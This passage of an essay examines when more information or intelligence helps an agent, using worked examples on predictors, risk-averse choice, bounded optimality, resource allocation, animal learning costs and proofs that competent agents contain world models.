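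Suppose first that Sia doesn't know the prediction. Learning that it was going to hand over the paperclip would be good news, because it would mean that the predictor had foreseen this and supplied 100. If it learned that it was going to keep the paperclip, that would mean the predictor had supplied none. Sia prefers 99 to 0, so it hands over the paperclip.

If Sia knows the prediction, it learns nothing more about the gift from its choice. If it has received 100 paperclips, it would rather keep 100 than 99, and if it has received none, it would rather have 0 than −1. Sia therefore keeps the paperclip whatever the predictor reveals. But a predictor that is never wrong will have foreseen this and given nothing.

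| Stage one | Stage two | Gift | Final number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 | Hand over 1 | 100 | 9 |
| Pay 90 | Keep it | 0 | −90 |
| Pay nothing | Hand over 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Pay nothing | Keep it | 0 | 0 |

Sia would like to follow the third row, but expects it would keep the paperclip after hearing the prediction. That leaves only the first and last rows to choose between at stage one, so it gives up 90 paperclips and ends with 9.

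A resolute agent gives up nothing at stage one, hears the prediction, hands over one paperclip anyway and ends with 99. An agent that could bind its future self would do the same. Gallow notes that even a resolute Sia would keep the paperclip if it started at stage two, already knowing the prediction and with no earlier plan to follow.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here because Sia's own acts are evidence about the fact it would learn, and because learning that fact changes how Sia will act. A causal decision theorist, which considers only what its acts would bring about, would keep the paperclip at stage two whether or not it knew the prediction. It would have no reason to give anything up to avoid learning the prediction in this game, and would end with 0. Gallow still thinks the same points about sequences of choices apply to causal decision theorists.

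Commitment removes the harm, but greater intelligence without commitment could increase it. Suppose Sia became able to work out the prediction by analysing its own program. Paying 90 paperclips would then no longer keep it ignorant of the prediction, and it would end with 0 paperclips instead of 9. Few people will ever face such a reliable predictor, but a program that others can copy and run is much easier to predict than a person.

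### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

Some agents give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010) that such an agent can be rational and can be right to decline free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it.

In Buchak's theory, an agent values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

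Suppose the walker with the umbrella is cautious in this way, with the same 0.3 chance of rain and the same payoffs as before. Leaving the umbrella yields 100 if the day is dry, but the walker now values that option at only 0.7² × 100 = 49. Without a forecast, the walker therefore carries the umbrella and gets 60.

A free forecast is right 70 per cent of the time, in wet weather and dry. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of one rises to about 0.84. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 0.84² × 100, or 71, so the walker leaves it. When the forecast predicts rain, the walker carries it. Out of 100 days, this produces 0 on 9 days, 60 on 42 and 100 on 49. Before hearing the forecast, the walker values that prospect at

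0.91² × 60 + 0.49² × 40 = 59.3

This is less than 60, so the walker should refuse to listen to the forecast. For a walker who maximized expected utility, the same forecast would raise the expected payoff from 70 to 74.2.

The cautious walker could listen to the forecast and carry the umbrella anyway, which would still be worth 60, but won't want to after hearing that the day will probably be dry. Galanis (2021) shows that, for a wide class of preferences, a single agent always prefers to receive more information if and only if it satisfies one half of a condition called dynamic consistency. This half requires that, when two plans differ only in what happens after a certain piece of news, an agent that would prefer one of them on hearing the news also prefers it beforehand. The walker violates this requirement by preferring to leave the umbrella behind after a dry forecast while preferring,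 in advance, a plan of carrying it regardless.

The same trouble can arise when an agent has imprecise beliefs, meaning a set of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. One cautious rule is to judge each act by the least favourable probability in the set. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld show that an agent following such a rule may pay to avoid free data.

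Suppose the courier in storm country can take the hill road, the coast road or a boat. The hill road is open with probability 0.60, and the boat arrives on time with probability 0.50. Without advice, the courier takes the hill road. Now suppose a stranger says which road will be open. The courier has no idea how likely the stranger is to tell the truth, and so considers every probability from 0 to 1. Whichever road the stranger names, the probability that each road is open could then be anything from 0 to 1. The courier judges each road by its least favourable case, in which it is certain to be closed, and takes the boat. Since the courier does this whichever road the stranger names, the probability of success falls from 0.60 to 0.50 even before the advice is heard.

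Philosophers call this widening of the range *dilation*. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent who represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict, and that ignoring it can avoid dilation. A courier who had decided beforehand to ignore the stranger would keep the 0.60. A record of the stranger's past advice would also help, by narrowing the range of probabilities the courier has to consider.

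Defenders of expected utility can treat these examples as evidence that the cautious rules are irrational. Buchak instead concludes that some rational agents have good reason to refuse evidence. But an agent can depart from expected utility theory without becoming averse to information. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* identifies exactly when a dynamically consistent agent will always prefer more informative signals, and its conditions do not require the independence axiom, which expected utility theory depends on. Knowing more hurts the cautious walker and the courier because they can't count on themselves to carry out the plan they now prefer.

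### Goals that include not knowing

An agent may also want not to know something. Bostrom allows for final goals that involve not knowing certain facts, and Gallow supposes that Sia might prefer not to know what the future holds. Someone who reads detective stories for the surprise has such a goal.

Here the agent dislikes having the knowledge itself, whereas in the other cases the harm comes from what the agent or somebody else does next. Good's proof gives a dry walk the same utility whether or not the walker knew that the day would be dry. But if a walker enjoys being surprised by the weather, a forecast directly lowers the walk's utility. The perfect forecast from the earlier example improved the ordinary walker's decisions by 18. A walker who loses 5 by knowing the weather in advance should still listen to it, but one who loses 20 should not. This is consistent with the theorem, which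 assumes that getting the information does not itself lower utility.

Neither commitment nor secrecy removes this harm, because it doesn't depend on what anyone does later. When the preference is someone else's, secrecy can prevent some of the harm. If someone reads a friend's diary, the friend may stop confiding in them. The reader could avoid this by keeping quiet, but would still have wronged the friend.

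Better reasoning can make unwanted knowledge harder to avoid, since a sharp reader of a detective novel may work out who the murderer is by the third chapter. It can also help an agent stay ignorant, because avoiding a fact often requires some idea of where it will come up. Someone who has recorded a football match and doesn't want to hear the result has to foresee which conversations it will come up in.

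Most goals of this kind concern only a few facts and leave the rest of an agent's intelligence as useful as before. An agent that wanted to be stupid in general would be an exception, though Bostrom remarks that if the desire were urgent, such an agent might not stay intelligent for long.

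## How the cost of thinking limits the ability worth having

Thinking takes time and energy that an agent could use for something else, even if nobody exploits the agent and it keeps to its plans. A courier who studies a map for an hour sets off an hour later, and a brain uses energy that the rest of the body could have used. Bostrom therefore allows that an agent might prefer to be less intelligent. How much ability is worth having depends partly on how useful it is in the agent's surroundings.

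### Simple rules in simple surroundings

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts about his environment and can calculate the best course of action. Simon thought that real people and firms often "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough. In *Models of Environment* (2016), Miłkowski counts the structure of the agent's environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory.

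Simon described an imaginary animal that needs only food in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). The animal lives in a network of branching paths, with food at a few random junctions. It can see a short way ahead, and it starves if it makes too many moves between meals. Its rule is to wander until it sees food, go there, eat and rest.

Suppose ten paths lead onward from every junction and the animal can make 100 moves between meals. Each move brings 100 new junctions into view if the animal can see two junctions ahead, and 1,000 if it can see three. The table gives the probability that it starves before its next meal.

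| Junctions with food | Sees two ahead | Sees three ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.00006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00006 | Practically 0 |

Where food is rare, seeing one junction further almost removes the danger. Where food is ten times as common, the shorter sight is already enough, and an animal would be worse off with longer sight if it had to give up much for it. Learning would not help in either place, because the location of one meal does not help predict the location of the next. If the food were mostly near water, an animal that could learn this would have an advantage over one that wandered.

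### When to stop deliberating

Simon's animal hardly calculates at all, but many agents have to decide how long to go on calculating. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with a value of its own:

Value of a computation = expected utility of the act chosen afterwards − expected utility of the act preferred now − cost of the delay

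This resembles the value of information, except that the agent may already have all the facts it needs and only need to work out what follows from them.

Suppose the courier in storm country has several sets of weather notes and can use any one set to predict, in a few minutes, which road will stay open. Each prediction is right on 75 mornings in 100, and the sets' errors are independent of one another. As before, the hill road stays open on 60 mornings in 100.

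| Verdicts so far | Probability of success if the courier leaves now | Gain from one more set, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| One for the hill road | 0.82 | 0 |
| One for the coast road | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The middle row has a zero because one contrary verdict would only lower the hill road's chances back to 0.60, and the courier would still take that road. A computation, like a forecast, has no value by itself if it can't change the decision.

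If working through each set of notes lowers the chance of arriving by noon by 0.05, the courier should work through one set, leave if it favours the hill road, and try another if it favours the coast. At 0.12, the courier should work through one set and then leave, whichever road it favours. At 0.20, the courier should leave immediately.

Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. After one verdict for the hill road, a single further set is useless for the decision, but two further sets would change it if both favoured the coast. If the courier runs one more set, and a second only if the first favours the coast, the probability of success rises by about 0.05. This is worthwhile if the penalty for each set is only 0.01.

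The same reasoning can justify satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose the courier is looking for a room for the night, and rooms are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. If the courier can already take a room worth *a*, inspecting one more raises the expected value of the best available room by (1 − *a*)²/2. If an inspection takes effort worth 0.02, the expected gain equals the effort when *a* is 0.8, so the courier should take the first room worth at least 0.8. If an inspection takes effort worth 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.6.

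But estimating the value of a computation also requires computation, whose value could be estimated in turn. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, argues that this regress ends because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further about how to act. That point exists, but a limited agent may be unable to find it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), observe that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem.

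### The best program for a particular machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the best program instead of the best act or the best deliberation. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. No program can play perfect chess under tournament rules on an ordinary computer, yet among the programs that fit on the computer, at least one has the best expected results. Russell and Subramanian call such a program bounded-optimal, and define it as

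l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

M is the machine and E is the set of environments it may meet. V is the expected utility of running the program on M, with each environment weighted by its probability. The designer supplies the utility function, which need not appear in the program.

Russell and Subramanian's main illustration is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Their separate numerical example has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the machine can use these procedures, and a procedure's quality is its probability of choosing the right bin. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter is worth 0, except in the last row of the table, where a letter in the wrong bin is worth −1.

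| Conditions | 2-second procedure | 5-second procedure | 7-second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter arrives after 6 seconds | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Next letter arrives after 10 seconds | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Next letter arrives at a random time within 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Random arrival, machine twice as fast | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Random arrival, original machine, −1 for a wrong bin | −0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |

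Which procedure an agent should have depends on its environment, machine and utility function, not only on the procedure's accuracy. When letters arrive at random times on the original machine, the 5-second procedure is best, and running several procedures one after another does no better. The 7-second procedure becomes best if the letters always come 10 seconds apart, if the machine is twice as fast, or if mistakes do harm.

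A faster machine can make a more demanding way of thinking worthwhile, so an agent that expects better hardware may have reason to learn a skill that would only slow it down today.

Russell and Subramanian show that a single program can do well across different deadlines if its machine is faster by some fixed factor. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it would do at least as well on the faster machine as the best program does on the original one. For example, a program that isn't given its deadline can search for an answer for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. After the first run, its longest completed run is always at least a quarter of the time elapsed. On a machine four times as fast, it would do as well as a program that was given the deadline from the start, provided that longer runs never give worse answers.

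Omohundro describes an even more general result. In 2002, Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that solves any large enough well-defined problem in at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm for that problem. It spends most of its time running the best method found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another method is faster. Omohundro says the result isn't directly practical, and the problems an agent meets may never be large enough for the guarantee to apply. Still, a fivefold slowdown matters much less to an agent with plenty of spare computing power than to a courier with ten minutes left.

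Limits on computation can even help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. When two unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to betray each other throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player has fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. The theorem requires limits on both players, so it isn't a reason for either one to stay simple if the other doesn't.

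### Dividing resources among abilities

An agent with limited resources has to decide how much of each ability to have. Omohundro proposes a resource balance principle for this choice, which he derives from the case of two programs that share a fixed amount of storage space. A larger version of a program can usually run faster, for instance because it stores answers it would otherwise recompute, but each addition tends to save less time than the one before. If moving a little space from one program to the other would speed up the second more than it slowed down the first, the agent should move it. At the best division, an extra unit of space would provide the same speedup in either program.

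In symbols, if the programs contribute U₁ and U₂ to the agent's utility and share an amount S, the best division gives the first an amount s such that

U₁′(s) = U₂′(S − s)

where U′ is the extra utility from a small extra amount. Omohundro applies the same rule to learning time, the accuracy of calculations, the sizes of a heart and lungs, and which concepts deserve their own words. In a later article, Omohundro also applies it to sense organs and memories.

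Suppose a robot has 10 units of hardware to divide between memory, m, and perception, p. Its job is to answer customers' questions about past deliveries, and its performance is 3√m + √p. Its owner then reassigns it to watch the roads for closures, where its performance is √m + 3√p.

| Job and division | Memory | Perception | Performance | Gain rate for memory | Gain rate for perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
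| Answering questions, best division | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Watching roads, old division | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Watching roads, best division | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two columns give the gain per unit from a very small addition of hardware. After the change of job, a small addition to perception is worth nine times as much as the same addition to memory. The robot should keep converting memory into perception until it has moved 8 of its 10 units. It will then be better at watching the road and worse at archiving, with the same total hardware, so there is no single answer to whether it is smarter.

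Omohundro calls the principle universal, and the same rule does apply to every goal in the example. But it leads to opposite divisions for the two jobs, which supports Bostrom's claim that which abilities are useful depends on an agent's goals.

Dividing resources so that every ability has the same gain rate is best only under certain conditions. An ability that contributes nothing to an agent's goal should receive no resources, even though its gain rate is then lower than the others'. The rule can also fail when abilities are useful only in combination. For the agent that had to guess whether two bits matched, each sensor was useless without the other, so a search that adds one sensor at a time will stop before trying both together.

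### When a simple rule predicts better

In the examples so far, an agent with unlimited computing power would always use the more elaborate method. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that simple rules can be more accurate even for an agent like this. They study "ecological rationality", or how well a decision method fits its environment. One of their examples is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone using this rule checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first clue that distinguishes the cities. The rule ignores the remaining clues, but it often predicts as well as or better than methods that weigh every clue, especially when there are few examples to learn from.

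The explanation is that predictions can go wrong in different ways. Bias is the error that remains on average over many possible samples, because a rule is too simple to represent the real pattern. Variance is the error that comes from a rule's sensitivity to the particular sample it has learned from. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance

with an additional term for random noise when the rule has to predict a single new event.

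Suppose the courier wants to estimate the average time the hill road takes in each of the four seasons. The seasonal averages have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and single trips vary around their season's average with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. One method keeps a separate average for each season. It has no bias, but after n trips in each season its variance is 144/n. A simpler method uses one average for the whole year. It leaves out the differences between seasons, which adds 16 to the expected squared error, but it has four times as much data, so its variance is 36/n.

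| Trips in each season | Separate averages | One average | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 28 | 23 |
| 6 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| 36 | 4 | 17 | 4 |

The method that ignores the seasons is much more accurate when the courier has made three trips in each season. It is less accurate after twelve, because its bias doesn't shrink as the courier collects more data.

One could reply that a better reasoner would know when to use the simple rule, and the last column supports this. It shows the error of a courier who moves each season's average part of the way towards the yearly average, by an amount that depends on how much data there is. This courier has a lower error than either rule at every sample size. The result also fits Good's theorem that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by knowing which season each trip was in.

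However, to find the best blend, the courier must know how much the seasons differ and how much single trips vary. Three trips in each season are far too few to estimate the difference between seasons well, so the courier would need experience of other roads or advice from someone who had it. Choosing between rules also takes time, and a courier whose deliveries are all similar may do best to learn one good rule and never check whether it applies. Gigerenzer and Brighton's examples are evidence against the idea that more complicated reasoning is always more accurate. Good judgment about which rule to use may still be valuable, particularly to an agent that meets many different kinds of problem.

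### What learning costs animals

Biologists have measured what some animals give up for better minds. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes constitutive costs, which come from having an ability even if the animal never uses it, from induced costs, which come from learning or remembering something. An animal may also lose food or time by making mistakes while learning.

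Whether learning is worth these drawbacks depends on the environment. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) describes the usual view that variable environments favour learning and constant ones favour fixed responses, but cautions that learned and innate behaviour can affect each other's evolution. For learning to help, an animal's experience must also be a reliable guide to what it should do next. Suppose experience points to the better of two foods 85 per cent of the time. If the same food is better in 90 per cent of generations, an animal with an inborn preference for it will do better than a learner. If each food is better half the time, the learner will choose the better food 35 percentage points more often, though this leaves out the drawbacks of learning.

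Dunlap and Stephens (2009) note in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that researchers had few hard facts about how learning evolves. They bred fruit flies under different combinations of change and reliability, and better learning evolved where the best choice varied and experience was reliable. According to *Experimental evolution of cognition*, a page about Dunlap's laboratory research, the group lost its evolved populations when the pandemic closed the laboratory, so those flies can't be tested again.

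Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had already bred fruit flies in conditions that favoured learning. For three hours, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. They swapped the bitter fruit every generation, so an inborn preference for either fruit would have been wrong half the time. They bred five populations this way and kept five control populations that never encountered quinine.

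Within about 20 generations the selected flies learned noticeably better. By generation 47 they changed their preference after one 45-minute session with quinine, whereas the control flies needed at least 135 minutes. After 315 minutes both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally well. The selected flies also remembered for longer. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent advantage in reproduction under the conditions of the experiment.

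To look for a cost, Mery and Kawecki put ten eggs from one of their populations in a tube with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain and a small amount of yeast, and counted how many of each survived to adulthood. Larvae from the selected populations competed less well than those from the controls. The larvae had never faced the choice of fruit used to select their ancestors, so the cost appears to be present even when the ability isn't used. Crossing the populations within each group did not remove the difference, so inbreeding is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment had only five populations of each kind, and an accidental insecticide poisoning had reduced one of them to about 20 adults ten generations earlier.

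Later work on flies found further signs of a trade-off. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, a difference that disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports worse learning in flies that had adapted to poor food. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment in which Kawecki and Brian Hollis forced flies into monogamy, so that males no longer had to find mates and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning.

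Such results don't prove that learning uses up resources the animal needs elsewhere. *Nematode mind*, a 2025 overview of research on learning in worms, points out that two traits can be negatively correlated for other reasons, such as one gene affecting both.

Liefting and colleagues' own experiment found much smaller disadvantages. They bred four populations of a parasitic wasp to learn quickly which colour signalled the fly pupae in which it lays its eggs. On a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 a perfect preference for the right colour, the average score rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations. The selected wasps' brains were the same size as the controls' brains. Their estimated risk of dying at any time was 1.22 times as high, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with no difference. The selected wasps still learned better at generation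 36, although the researchers had selected for learning only occasionally since generation 10. Liefting and colleagues conclude that modest trade-offs and constitutive costs do not determine how disadvantageous fast learning is in this species.

### Guppies with larger brains

The guppy experiments selected for brain size instead of learning. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* explains that researchers could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. They created three large-brained and three small-brained populations, starting from 75 pairs for each replicate.

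*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) summarizes an experiment on fish. After two generations, brains in the large-brained populations were 9 per cent larger than in the others. The researchers taught some females to expect food near a card with two symbols, and others near a card with four, then tested them without food. Large-brained females more often swam to the correct card. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males, and produced fewer offspring.

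The critics Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested that the large-brained females might have fed more during training, or had an inborn preference for one of the cards. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had fed daily, and that untrained fish from the same populations showed no significant difference in preference. The first reply is fairly strong, since the fish had no other food. The second is weaker, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference.

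Further tests gave mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. By the fifth generation, brains in the two groups differed by about 15 per cent in relative size and 12 per cent in number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice repeatedly switched, and found that brain size did not predict how they learned. A larger brain may therefore help guppies with some tasks but not others.

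Larger brains may also have different drawbacks in other species. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that large brains evolve in exchange for smaller guts, told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons among primates don't support a trade-off between gut and brain.

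A larger brain can be worth having even if it leaves an animal with fewer offspring. *The quick are the dead* (2018), a study of pheasants, mentions that large-brained guppies survived better when they lived with predators. In a tank without predators, the larger brain still has its drawbacks but loses one of its benefits. Among the pheasants, those slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild, which suggests that quick learning does not always help there. But this is a correlation, and the slow birds may have differed from the quick ones in other ways.

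### Does the sea squirt eat its brain?

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. Bostrom writes that it then digests part of its own brain because it has less need for complex information processing.

When the larva settles, it reabsorbs its tail and much of the nervous system it used to swim and to sense light and gravity. It also builds an adult nervous system, including a ganglion that helps control the openings through which it pumps water. The popular version of this story, in which the animal eats its brain and lives without one, is therefore wrong. Biologists usually reserve the name "cerebral ganglion" for the adult brain, but Bostrom uses it for the part the larva digests.

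Bostrom says only that the larva digests part of its brain, which is more careful than the popular version. The animal still illustrates his point that useful abilities depend on an agent's situation, because it has no use for steering once it is cemented to a rock. But it replaces one set of abilities with another, much as the robot converted memory into perception, so the adult is not simply a less intelligent larva.

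### Costs an agent can choose

Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, while an agent that enhances itself can aim at any final goal. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, flies evolved to learn better because good learners had more offspring, whether or not learning served anything a fly might want. Selection also can't favour an ability that will only become useful many generations later, whereas an agent that foresees a faster machine or a more changeable environment can prepare for it.

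The same arithmetic of change and reliability applies to machines. If the hill road were open on 90 mornings in 100, a robot courier whose forecasts were right 85 per cent of the time would do better to take the hill road every day than to follow its forecasts, just as the animal with the inborn preference would do better not to learn. The animal experiments are evidence that such differences between environments affect which abilities evolve.

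The sizes of the costs are much harder to transfer from animals to programs. A guppy needs extra food to support a larger brain, and it may not be able to find any. A program can sometimes run on additional hardware, and its owner may be able to copy a skill from another program without repeating the training. The program can also store a skill and load it only when needed, which would make the constitutive cost very small. Using the skill would still take time and energy, and acquiring a new one could involve damaging mistakes.

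Some animals can also do this to a limited extent. Fruit flies become less resistant to hunger and thirst when they form long-term memories, and Liefting and colleagues cite research suggesting that they may stop forming such memories when they are starving.

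## Which abilities a set of tasks makes necessary

An ability can be worth having without being necessary. The courier in storm country does much better with forecasting but can still deliver most parcels without it. But for some sets of tasks, every agent that does well must have certain knowledge. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to prove what that knowledge is.

### Regulators and models

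In 1956 W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which applies to regulators, meaning devices or agents that try to hold something steady. Suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot, and any one setting of a heating system produces a different room temperature in each kind of weather. If the system has only two settings, the room will have at least two temperatures over the year, however well somebody uses them. Holding it at one temperature takes at least three settings. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses the regulator can make.

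A regulator needs enough responses, and it also has to match them to the weather. In their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Roger Conant and Ashby tried to prove what this matching requires. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes their argument, a good regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than necessary. Conant and Ashby proved that such a regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. They interpreted the list of these responses as a model of the system.

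The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the fixed response can be the same for every state. If thick walls keep a room at one temperature all year, somebody who never touches the heating regulates the temperature perfectly. By Conant and Ashby's standard this person has a model of the weather, although the policy "leave the heating off" contains no information about the weather. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

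### Goals made of sub-goals

A regulator has one task, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals. Their question comes from an old dispute in artificial intelligence. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning any representation of its surroundings. Others think flexible behaviour depends on a world model, an internal representation that an agent can use to predict the effects of its actions.

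The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends only on that state and that action. For example, when the courier is at the fork in storm country and takes the hill road, the probability of getting through is 0.6. These probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

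A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting simple ones in sequence and by allowing alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

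They measure competence by a failure rate, d. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best that any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would deal with the fault 80 per cent of the time and d is 0.1, this robot must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition does not restrict how the robot works or how its makers trained it.

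### How either-or goals reveal what an agent knows

Competence at such goals can reveal a transition probability. Suppose the courier must take the hill road from the fork 25 times, returning to the fork after each attempt. Before starting, the courier chooses whether to whistle or ring a bell. After whistling, the courier succeeds by getting through at most k times, and after ringing the bell, by getting through more than k times.

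The courier can't influence how often the road is open, so the only decision that matters is which signal to give. The table shows the probability of success after each signal.

| k | Whistle: at most k times | Bell: more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A courier who always makes the better choice rings the bell when k is 14 or less and whistles when k is 15 or more. An observer who has never seen the hill road can then estimate the probability that it is open as 15/25, or 0.60.

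A less competent courier reveals the probability less exactly. If d is 0.3, the courier may give the worse signal whenever that signal is at least 70 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 14, whistling is about 71 per cent as likely to succeed as ringing the bell, and at k = 15, ringing the bell is about 74 per cent as likely to succeed as whistling. The switch could therefore come at 14, 15 or 16, and the observer could estimate the probability as 0.56, 0.60 or 0.64.

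Each attempt has two sub-goals: taking the hill road, and then getting through or failing to. So 25 attempts plus the opening signal make a goal of depth 51. An observer who sets similar goals for every state, action and next state can work out all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The observer needs only about n such goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of that depth.

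### How accurate the model has to be

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

where P is the true transition probability.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent that can handle goals about four times as deep must know the probabilities about twice as accurately. Even an agent that often fails must know them accurately if its goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate at depth 201 must know them as accurately as a perfect agent at depth 51. For any failure rate below 1, the possible error in the agent's knowledge of the probabilities shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

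The error of 0.02 in the last row is small, but it is twice the probability itself. If a bridge collapses on one crossing in a hundred, an agent could meet the standard at depth 51 while behaving as though the bridge never collapsed. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to question each agent about goals of different depths. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

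| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions gave better estimates up to a point, but they could not extract knowledge that an agent had not learned. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well from agents with a low average failure rate, so it seems to tolerate uneven competence.

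However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, so we have to rely on the proof for that claim.

### Agents that care only about the next step

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next step, we can't infer any limit on a transition probability from its choices.

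Suppose a courier has one chance to cross a river and chooses the north ferry over the south ferry. If the choice is optimal, the north ferry is at least as likely to be running as the south ferry. But the north ferry's probability of running could still be anything from 0 to 1, because the choice would be optimal if both ferries always ran or if neither ever did. Asking about other destinations gives more comparisons of the same kind, and an agent can get them all right without knowing any of the probabilities.

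An agent needs a world model when it has to combine steps. To decide whether 25 attempts are likely to yield more than 14 successes, the courier needs to know how often the road is open, which a ranking of roads doesn't show.

### Average performance

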